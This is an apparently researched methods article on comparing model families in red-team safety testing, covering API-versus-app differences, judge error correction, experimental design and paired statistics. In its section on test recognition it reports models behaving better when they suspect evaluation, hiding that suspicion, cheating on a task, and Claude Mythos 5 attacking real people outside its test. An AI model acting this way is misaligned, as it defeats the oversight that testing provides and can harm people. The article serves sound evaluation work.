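Fable 5.1 came last in both API columns, but on claude.ai it came first for conversations and missed first place for single requests by 0.01 points. The API order for conversations means little, because the margins of error are 3 to 6 points, but the API shortfall on single requests is well outside the margins. Someone who tested Fable 5.1 through the API and a rival through its app would blame Fable 5.1 for failures that the app's prompt mostly prevents.

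### Settings to fix, vary or record

| Setting | How it can pass for a family difference | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A developer can change the model behind an unchanged name | Fix a dated version where one exists; record the test dates |
| System prompt | One family gets safety instructions and the other doesn't | Fix it for bare models; for products, keep each developer's own and record that |
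| Reasoning effort | "High" can mean different amounts of reasoning in two families | Vary it within each family; record the tokens used |
| Temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) | Extra randomness adds successes when attackers get many attempts | Fix it at each developer's default; record the value |
| Reply limit | A low limit cuts off long replies before the harmful part | Fix it high enough that replies rarely reach it; record how many do |
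| Memory of other conversations | Earlier sessions influence later ones | Fix it as off; vary it only in a separate product test |
| Outside safety filters | A filter blocks what the model would have said | Vary them, on and off, where possible; otherwise record them |
| Shortening of old turns | One target sees less of the conversation than another | Fix it as off for bare models; record it for products |

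Testers need to match the actual reasoning effort, not just its label. In Cisco's study, turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, so an unnoticed mismatch could change scores more than most differences between families do. Anthropic averages results with reasoning on and off for models that offer both, but Fable 5.1 always reasons, so two scores in the same column can come from different settings. Testers comparing families should publish results for each reasoning level separately.

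Two products can produce different test results because of their filters, even when they use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards around Fable. A test on those subjects could therefore find a large gap between the two products. Testers should log blocks by a filter separately from refusals by the model, if the product shows which is which.

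Chat products may also drop the oldest turns of a long conversation or replace them with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In the earlier example, family G used 200 tokens per turn and family H used 850. If both products kept only the latest 8,000 tokens, G would still have the whole conversation at turn 40, but H would have only about the last nine turns. H might benefit from losing a concession it made at turn 5. It might also become easier to fool because it had lost the early signs of what the user wanted.

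For bare models, testers can send the full conversation every time and check that it fits in the context window. If a product shortens the conversation, testers should leave that feature on, because users get it too, and find out roughly when it starts. To do this, they can run a few extra harmless sessions that mention an arbitrary detail at turn 1, such as a cat's name, and ask for it at turn 10, 20 or 40. A wrong answer suggests that the detail has been lost, but a right answer doesn't prove that everything else was kept. The judge should still read the full transcript, because the user has received all of it.

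### The same model through an API and in an app

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton audit, tested how well an API stands in for the app that people use. It compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website with the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the website's models. The paper reports 56 conversations of 20 turns, using the same 14 opening messages for each model on each interface. The messages concerned conspiracies, signs of mania and speculative theories. The open model Kimi K2 played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking.

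On the website, research assistants pasted in every message by hand. They used new paid accounts and a temporary-chat mode, to stop one conversation from influencing the next. Two assistants graded each conversation, marking every instance of four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion, with a strength from 1 to 3. These are the average totals per reply:

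| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Good behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help (one of the good behaviours) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved worse than ChatGPT-5 both on the website and through the API, but the gap in bad behaviours was about twice as large through the API (10.8, compared with 5.1 on the website). The two models' scores for suggesting outside help differed by a factor of 75 through the API but were nearly equal on the website.

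The evidence of an interface effect is much stronger for ChatGPT-4o than for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o's bad-behaviour scores differ by 5.3 between the API and the website, more than twice the standard error if the conversations are independent. ChatGPT-5's differ by only 0.3, which could easily be chance. The API version of ChatGPT-4o began with more escalation and delusion reinforcement than the website version, but the two were alike after turn 15.

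The audit can't identify the cause. The website may add a system prompt, filters and tools. OpenAI has also announced that it may pass sensitive conversations to another model, so some of the website's "ChatGPT-4o" replies may have come from a different model. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test memory, because they had switched it off.

Results for the API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark used the same 14 messages and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When the Princeton team ran them in October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. GPT-5 was the judge both times, but human graders put the October ratio at only 2.6 to 1. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed, which makes a change in ChatGPT-5 the likelier explanation.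 The API name they used always points to the latest version.

Testers should alternate between families throughout a campaign instead of finishing one before starting the next. Repeating a small fixed set of sessions at the start, middle and end will show whether any target has changed. Because pasting thousands of messages into the apps by hand is impractical, testers can run the main campaign through APIs and repeat a random subset in every family's app. If the gap between families is different in the apps, testers shouldn't use the API results to support claims about the apps' users.

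### When the target recognises a test

A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from an automated audit in Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These are all Claude models, so recognition varies even within a family. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. That criticism is fair, because the size and direction of the effect matter more to a comparison than how often awareness occurs.

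Suppose families X and Y both fail in 30% of the sessions they take to be real and 5% of those they recognise as tests. If X recognises 20% of the sessions and Y 60%, the measured rates are

$$\text{X: } 0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 25\%$$

$$\text{Y: } 0.4 \times 30\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 15\%$$

Y looks much safer, although real users would get the same 30% from both.

One quick experiment suggests that such effects can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment used a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing,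 so it is weak evidence about the average effect.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed models' awareness of a test and fell when they added it. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned cybersecurity test. In reruns, the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Testers therefore can't treat the failure rate in a test as a minimum for real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is simulated. This is also the right rule for ranking models, because dropping the sessions in which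 a model recognised the test would select on something the model influences.

Long sessions give a simulated user more chances to do something implausible. In one Princeton conversation, the simulated user, Kimi K2, claimed to have called a crisis line, travelled in an ambulance and reached hospital, apparently while still typing to ChatGPT-5. It had been instructed to avoid pretending to do things in real life. If target models detect such slips and respond more cautiously, they will seem to grow safer as sessions get longer.

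Repetition can also reveal that a scenario is a test. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, all of which the model had openly recognised as tests.

Realism checks can find such giveaways. Testers can mix their transcripts with real conversations, remove the targets' replies, and ask people to pick out the tests. If people do much better than chance, the user messages need to be more realistic. Testers can also record, for each turn, how often each family's replies mention that the conversation may be a test.

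But models can recognize tests far more often than they say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity. Apollo has a professional interest in getting that access, but transcripts alone can't settle whether a model recognized a test.

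Testers without such access can copy the one-line experiment by telling the model, in a random half of each family's sessions, that it is being tested. A large difference between the halves shows that the family's behaviour depends on whether it identifies the session as a test. If there is no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the target may behave the same way in tests or may already have identified every session as one. Neither result gives the failure rate that real users would see.

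### How judge errors create a gap

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a session in which the target behaved well. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean sessions that it flags by mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate and $m$ the measured one. Real failures make up a share $\alpha$ of the sessions and clean ones make up $1-\alpha$, so

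$$m = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look worse. In their example, both models truly fail half the time. For every 100 sessions:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures the judge flags | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
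| Clean sessions the judge flags | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |

The judge is 80% accurate on each family but creates a 14-point gap between them. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this problem.

The bias also depends on how often the target fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, with B's error rates, the measured failure rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. A family that never failed would still have a measured failure rate of 30%. False positives therefore inflate the rate most for the families that resist attacks best.

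### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It recovers the right answer for both families:

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.46 - 0.16}{0.76 - 0.16} = 0.50 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.50$$

To estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, testers need a sample of sessions labelled by both humans and the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) defines the TPR as the share of sessions humans labelled as failures that the judge also flagged, and the FPR as the share of sessions humans labelled as clean that the judge flagged.

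The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as the condition TPR > FPR. It becomes unstable when the two rates are close, because the formula divides by their difference. A 3-point error in the measured rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate when the difference is 0.6, and a 30-point error when it is 0.1.

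Each family also needs its own error rates. If testers applied A's error rates to B in the example, they would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The false gap would be 23 points, compared with 14 points if they made no correction.

Fiedler (2026) found this problem with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where AI judges marked answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one judge's TPR and FPR differed by 0.09 for Gemma's answers but by 0.38 for Qwen's. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction. The same arithmetic applies to safety judging, though the size of the problem may differ because these judges were marking exam answers.

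Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the failure rate that humans found in a random labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the human-labelled rate, $m_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on the unlabelled sessions, $m_{\text{labelled}}$ is its rate on the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. A poor judge gets little weight, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels and doesn't become extreme. However, every family needs its own labelled sample.

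No formula can correct the results of a judge that finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions over several turns, describes a batch in which the judge reported a 0% failure rate. It concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels. A model family with a perfect score therefore needs human checking as much as one with a bad score.

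### Errors that change with length, style and persona

Judge errors can accumulate over a session. Say a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently of one another, and the testers count a session as failed if it flags any reply. The share of clean sessions that it flags is then

$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 5\% \quad \text{for 5 turns}, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\% \quad \text{for 40 turns}$$

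If a judge scores each reply separately, its false alarms add up, and a perfectly safe target would seem to weaken badly in long conversations. Scoring the session as a whole avoids this, but a judge reading 40 turns may overlook one bad reply in the middle. Whichever method testers choose, they have to measure the judge's errors on the same unit as the published rate, because error rates for single replies can't correct a per-session rate.

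A model's writing style can also mislead a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite a finding that attacks seem to succeed less often when replies are longer, which judging errors may explain. An assigned persona can cause errors too. In the persona experiment, the judge counted evasive replies in the Michael Scott persona as compliance.

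Some disagreements are about what counts as success. On questions about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail to reduce harm. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have favoured families that answer this way. Testers should write down in advance how to score partial help, and rescore every family if they change the rule.

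### Checking the judge on every family

People should label sessions from every family and every length band (such as 1–5, 6–20 and 21–40 turns), and from each main persona if the report makes claims about personas. When failures are rare, testers can label more of the sessions that the judge flagged, because a purely random sample would contain few failures, as long as they weight the results to correct for this.

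For example, a judge flags 100 of 1,000 sessions with one family. People read all 100 and find 70 real failures. They also read a random 100 of the other 900 and find 4, which represent an estimated 36 among all 900. The estimated true rate is (70 + 36) / 1,000, or 10.6%, and the judge's TPR is 70 / 106, or 66%. Without scaling the 4 up to 36, the TPR would seem to be 70 / 74, or 95%. The estimate is still rough, since each failure found in the unflagged sample moves the true rate by 0.9 points.

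Human labels also contain errors. In the Princeton audit, the two assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 across all behaviours and 0.09 for harmful advice. Overall, each assistant agreed slightly more with the GPT-5 judge than with the other assistant. At least two people should label each session independently, with a third settling disagreements, and testers should publish how often the first two agreed.

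Human and AI judges should not see the model's name. The Princeton assistants graded ChatGPT's replies as they pasted them in, so they knew which product they were scoring. Even without the name, judges, like human attackers, may recognise a family by its style. Chouldechova and colleagues also note evidence that AI judges favour their own output. Testers can use a judge from outside the families under test, or publish results from two judges made by different developers.

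The same rule should also determine how much of the conversation every judge sees. A final reply may look harmless even though it completes something dangerous that the target began ten turns earlier, so a sensible default is to show the judge everything up to and including the reply it is scoring. If long transcripts have to be cut, testers should cut them at the same number of turns for every family and check the judge's errors on the cut versions.

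### Harmless requests

A target that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of attacks, so testers also need control sessions with harmless goals, using the same personas and lengths as the attacks. The harmless goals should sound sensitive, because almost any model will help with a recipe. For attacks about poisons, a question about storing medicines safely is a better control.

Anthropic's results show the trade-off on a small scale. With the claude.ai system prompt, Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests better but refused 1.54% of harmless ones, up from 0.59% through the API. Fable 5.1's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. These tests used single messages, so they don't show whether a model becomes needlessly suspicious after 30 turns with an anxious user.

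Control sessions can also reveal broken products and judging errors. A product that returns only error messages will look safe on attacks but fail every control. If the judge flags a harmless session, it has probably made a mistake, which is an early warning of false positives. Human labels are still needed, because the judge may misread a refusal that repeats the wording of a dangerous request more easily than an ordinary chat. Testers should publish each family's refusals of harmless requests beside its attack success rate, not merge the two into one score as the Safety Index does.

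## How should the sessions be arranged, counted and analysed?

Testers can rarely run every combination of length, history, persona, attacker and judge, so they have to choose which sessions to run. This section uses an invented campaign, with invented results, to show how these choices fit together. The campaign compares three model families, Alder, Birch and Cedar, using two models from each, Large and Small. The testers draw 60 goals at random from a longer list of harmful requests.

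Every session opens with one of five histories: none, 10 or 40 turns of neutral conversation, or 10 or 40 turns on the goal's subject. The testers replay these word for word. An AI attacker then pursues the goal live for up to ten turns, either without a persona or as a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent. A session counts as a failure if the target misbehaves at any point during the live turns.

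### Crossing the conditions

To *cross* two factors is to run every level of one with every level of the other. Five histories and four persona conditions make 20 combinations, so crossing them with every goal and every model takes

$$60 \times 20 \times 6 = 7{,}200 \text{ sessions}$$

Crossing reveals interactions that separate tests of history and persona would miss, such as a persona that works only after a long conversation.

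*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety conversations that include images, contains a small crossed experiment with two versions of each of 60 cases. The versions differ only in one earlier user message. In one case, the garage clearance is 2.10 m and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 m or 2.00 m high. Four models answered each version three times, giving 180 trials per model and version. The table shows how often each model went along with the user's plan.

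| Model | Danger present | Danger removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0 |

GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan about five times as often as Claude when the danger was present, and it still went along more often than Claude when the danger was removed. Removing the danger changed both models' rates by about 70 points. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from general caution, which a test of only the dangerous versions couldn't have shown. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, so its own results deserve the most doubt.

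### A quarter of the sessions

The invented campaign can keep all 20 combinations and still run only 1,800 sessions, if each goal gets five of them. The testers sort the goals into 15 groups of four on similar subjects. Within each group, they assign the goals at random to the rows of this table:

| | No history | 10 neutral turns | 10 on-topic turns | 40 neutral turns | 40 on-topic turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
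| Goal 1 | No persona | Nurse | Novelist | Parent | No persona |
| Goal 2 | Nurse | Novelist | Parent | No persona | Nurse |
| Goal 3 | Novelist | Parent | No persona | Nurse | Novelist |
| Goal 4 | Parent | No persona | Nurse | Novelist | Parent |

Each group of four goals covers every combination exactly once. The design is therefore *balanced*, meaning that every persona appears equally often with every history, so a high failure rate after 40 turns can't come from the nurse persona appearing more often in those sessions. The columns for no history and 40 on-topic turns always share a persona, so the testers should shuffle the column headings for each new group.

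All six models get the same five sessions for each goal, which keeps the comparison fair. If every model drew its own five combinations, one might get the long on-topic history with the easiest goals and another with the hardest. Random draws would even this out in a very large campaign, but not reliably in one with 60 goals.

The smaller design gives less precise results for individual combinations of history and persona. Each model has 300 sessions, 60 with each history and 75 with each persona condition, but only 15 with each combination. At a failure rate of 25%, the margin of error for 15 sessions is about 22 percentage points either way. The testers can report rates by history and by persona, but they should treat a striking result for "nurse after 40 neutral turns" as a lead to follow up.

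Experimenters with more factors often have to leave out some combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five features of small language models, each either on or off. Its main analysis used 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen to separate the effects of single features from those of pairs. Some effects of three or more features remain mixed in, and the 16 don't include the combination with every feature off. In a red-team campaign, that combination would be the session with no history and no persona, which readers need as a baseline.

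*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a plan for testing systems that look up documents, uses an algorithm to pick 242 of 30,720 possible set-ups. Its statistical model has 232 quantities to estimate, which leaves only ten spare runs for judging how noisy the results are. A red team with 20 combinations does not need to risk such a weak estimate of the noise.

### Running order and the pilot

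The six sessions that share a goal, a history and a persona form a *block*. The testers run each block within a short period and randomise both the order of the six models within it and the order of the 300 blocks. If the attacker's developer updates it halfway through the campaign, all six models will have faced each version about equally often.

*Transformed in Translation* (2026), an experiment on how language models turn scientific theories into programs, used 16 randomised blocks for its 320 programs. Each request was independent and included none of the other theories or the model's earlier work. Red-team sessions need the same separation, which means starting a fresh conversation each time with memory off.

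Before the main campaign, the testers run a pilot with 12 goals from outside the 60. They run five sessions per goal with each of the six models, 360 in total. From these they roughly estimate how often the models fail, how often two models disagree and how similar the sessions on one goal are, and they use all three estimates to decide how large the campaign has to be. They leave the pilot's results out of the final scores because they will have changed the procedure after seeing them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording each such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

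A pilot can also include a *null test*, in which the testers enter one model twice under two labels. Any difference between the two sets of results is noise, and a large one points to a fault in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check, adapting its method from earlier work that also included cases with a known effect. A red team could create such a case by adding an old model known to be weak. If the test doesn't separate that model from the others, it won't detect subtler differences.

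*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small crossed pilot to find where scores vary most. In a test of 141 replies from four models to safety prompts, the choice among three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, and that a design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only another 5%.

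Those shares describe uncertainty in an average safety score. A ranking depends more on whether a judge is stricter with one family than with another, so testers should check for that in the pilot.

### Three hundred sessions are fewer than they look

Suppose that Alder Large fails in 27% of its sessions and Birch Large in 23%. Because the two models had the same 300 sessions, the testers can compare them pair by pair:

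| | Birch Large fails | Birch Large doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Large fails | 45 | 36 |
| Alder Large doesn't fail | 24 | 195 |

Only the 60 pairs in which the models disagree, 20% of the total, separate them. Write $D$ for the share of disagreements, $\delta$ for the difference in failure rates and $n$ for the number of pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

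$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D-\delta^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.04^2}{300}} \approx 5.0 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two sets of sessions as unrelated would give 6.9 points. Matching removes the noise that comes from some goals being easy against both models.

Statisticians have long used paired comparisons, but they were uncommon in language-model testing when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the formulas for them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, imagined two models called Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scored higher on two of the three tests, but only Galleon's single win was larger than chance could easily explain.

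The 300 pairs aren't independent, though, because they cover only 60 goals. If Alder Large writes a certain kind of scam message and Birch Large refuses, the same thing will probably happen when the user is a nurse instead of a novelist. If the five sessions on a goal always gave the same difference between the models, running five would reveal no more than running one.

The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures this similarity. As *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it for matched tests, it is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between tasks, as opposed to between repeats of one task. With $m$ sessions per goal, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*:

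$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that the pilot would replace with an estimate. Dividing 300 by 2.2 gives about 136, so the sessions provide as much information as about 136 independent pairs. The margin of error widens by a factor of the square root of 2.2, from 5.0 to about 7.5 points. The 4-point gap between Alder Large and Birch Large could then be anything from 3.5 points in Alder's favour to 11.5 in Birch's.

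Real tests can be much worse. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, each rule produced about 45 questions, and a model's answers to them were nearly always right or wrong together. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a single model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

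When comparing models, the correlation used to calculate the effective sample size has to come from the differences between models, not from each model's own results. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), the raw results had a correlation of 0.258 within each prompt, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. Applying that correction to a comparison of models would have been a mistake. Every model had answered the same prompts, so the effect of prompt difficulty shared by all the models cancelled out, which made the comparison more precise.

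Testers also have to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur describes a system card in which 4 of 328 prompts, about 1.2%, caused a failure. The model had answered each prompt five times and the judge had scored all 1,640 answers, but the card omitted the number of failed answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often an individual user would see a failure. In the invented campaign, the testers publish both the failures per session and the number of goals on which each model failed at least once.

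### More sessions or more goals?

For $G$ goals with $m$ sessions each, the margin for two models is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{(D-\delta^2)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{Gm}}$$

which makes it easy to compare ways of spending a larger budget:

| Goals | Sessions per goal and model | Sessions in total | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 1,800 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 20 (full crossing) | 7,200 | 6.5 |
| 240 | 5 | 7,200 | 3.7 |

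Running the full crossing costs four times as much and narrows the margin by one point. Spending the same money on 180 more goals halves the margin. Even an unlimited number of sessions on the original 60 goals would leave a margin of about 6.2 points, if the correlation stayed at 0.3. The full crossing is still worth considering when the main question is about particular combinations, because it gives each combination 60 sessions per model instead of 15.

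A margin of 7.5 points doesn't mean that the campaign will usually detect a gap of 7.5 points. If the true gap were exactly that wide, half of all such campaigns would miss it. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a gap $\delta$ with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance, and with the design effect added, it becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{(D-\delta^2)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{\delta^2}$$

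With 300 sessions per model, the campaign has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points. To detect a 5-point gap as reliably, the testers would need nearly 1,400 sessions per model, or about 275 goals with five sessions each. If they can't find that many good goals, they should say before starting that the campaign can't reliably detect small gaps.

### A regression model for the whole campaign

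Comparing models two at a time ignores much of the structure in the data. A *logistic regression* uses all 1,800 sessions together to estimate how each factor changes the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a session fails. For family $f$, model $m$, history $h$, persona $q$ and goal $g$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + F_f + H_h + P_q + (FH)_{fh} + (FP)_{fq} + (HP)_{hq} + M_m + G_g + (GM)_{gm}$$

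The testers choose a baseline, here Alder with no history and no persona. The terms then have these meanings:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ | The log-odds of failure in the baseline condition |
| $F_f$ | How far Birch or Cedar differs from Alder with no history and no persona |
| $H_h$, $P_q$ | How each history or persona changes the result for Alder |
| $(FH)_{fh}$ | Whether a history affects another family more or less than it affects Alder |
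| $(FP)_{fq}$ | The same for a persona |
| $(HP)_{hq}$ | Whether a persona's effect changes with the history |
| $M_m$ | How far a model lies from its family's average |
| $G_g$ | How easy a goal is to obtain from every model |
| $(GM)_{gm}$ | Whether a goal is especially easy to obtain from one model |

$F_f$ measures the gap between two families only in the baseline condition, though it is commonly misread as the overall gap. To get an overall gap, the testers use the fitted model to predict the failure rate under each condition and average the predictions. They should also publish the interactions as predicted percentages, because log-odds can give a different impression from percentage points. In *DailySafe*, removing the danger raised the rates at which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 went along by almost the same number of percentage points, but it multiplied Claude's odds of going along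 by about 80 and GPT-6 Sol's by only 27.

The last three terms in the equation are *random effects*. The analysis treats the 60 goal difficulties as draws from a larger population and estimates how widely they spread, rather than estimating each as a separate fixed number. Messing recommends this approach for test items when the conclusion should extend to similar items that might have been chosen.

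Leaving out the random effect $(GM)_{gm}$, which captures the goals on which one model is unusually weak, would make the reported margins too narrow. $G_g$ alone doesn't account for the correlation of 0.3, because a goal that is easy against all six models cancels out when the testers compare two of them.

Omitting a term from the statistical model can also make margins of error too wide. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open language models on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error for the gap between two language models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question, which all six had answered, reduced it to 0.0130. The invented campaign's closest equivalent to a question is a block, so the testers can add a random effect for each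 of the 300 blocks.

This regression estimates 36 numbers before the random effects. The campaign's 516 failures are probably enough for that. If the models had failed in only 2% of sessions, there would be 36 failures, one for each number, and the results would be worthless. The testers would then have to drop the interactions or run harder attacks. They should also watch for "singular" fit warnings, which usually mean that the software has set the spread of some random effect to zero. This happened to Mandujano Reyes with simulated data that had weak clustering built in, and the fitted model showed no clustering.

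NIST demonstrates statistical models of this type on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It finds that they can estimate performance on a wider population of questions more precisely than simple averages, and can also show where variation comes from. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, the tested language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions. On the first set, results were fairly consistent between attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the second, results varied more between attempts, and the questions were closer in difficulty. In red teaming, the first pattern would be a reason to test more goals, and the second would give more reason to repeat sessions.

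The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as normally distributed goal difficulties, and NIST recommends disclosing them. NIST's examples are all benchmarks. A separate NIST draft from January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also covers only automated benchmarks, though the agency expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Red teams that use these methods are therefore adapting them to a harder case, in which an attacker responds to the target.

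### Resampling goals as a simpler check

The *bootstrap* gives margins of error without a regression. The testers draw 60 goals at random from their list of 60, putting each one back after drawing it, so some goals appear twice and others not at all. For every goal drawn, they keep all 30 of its sessions, which preserves both the matching between models and the similarity within goals. They recalculate the six failure rates and ranks, and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range for each number:

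| Model | Failure rate | Rank | 95% range of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch Small | 19% | 1 | 1–3 |
| Birch Large | 23% | 2 | 1–4 |
| Cedar Large | 25% | 3 | 1–4 |
| Alder Large | 27% | 4 | 2–5 |
| Alder Small | 34% | 5 | 4–5 |
| Cedar Small | 44% | 6 | 6 |

The campaign clearly shows which model is weakest but not which is strongest. A leaderboard with only the third column would hide this. Resampling individual sessions instead of whole goals would make the ranges too narrow, for the same reason that 300 sessions count as only about 136 pairs. If the bootstrap and regression results differ widely, the testers should first suspect the regression's assumptions.

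Six models form 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons some gaps will look significant by chance. In simulations of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19% of the time, although each test had a 5% error rate. Among the six real models, five pairs seemed to differ before correction for the number of comparisons, but only three did afterwards. In the invented campaign, the standard correction for all 15 pairs would widen the margin from 7.5 to about 11 points. If the testers commit beforehand to only the three comparisons between the Large models, the margin would widen to about 9 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs matched and clustered comparisons with such corrections.

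*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows a matched analysis on a very small scale. Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine synthetic personas to test whether a chatbot would confirm a user's unsupported beliefs. They ran each persona through three 12-turn conversations: one with regular reminders to stay grounded, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. Two AI judges scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed the beliefs.

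The reminders lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 0.73. The researchers checked this with a *sign-flip test*. If reminders had no effect, each persona's difference in score would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the real average can be compared with the average for every possible pattern of signs. Nine personas have $2^9 = 512$ patterns, and the reported p-value of 0.0078 corresponds to four of them giving an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The same test works in the invented campaign if the testers flip the signs of all five differences on a goal together.

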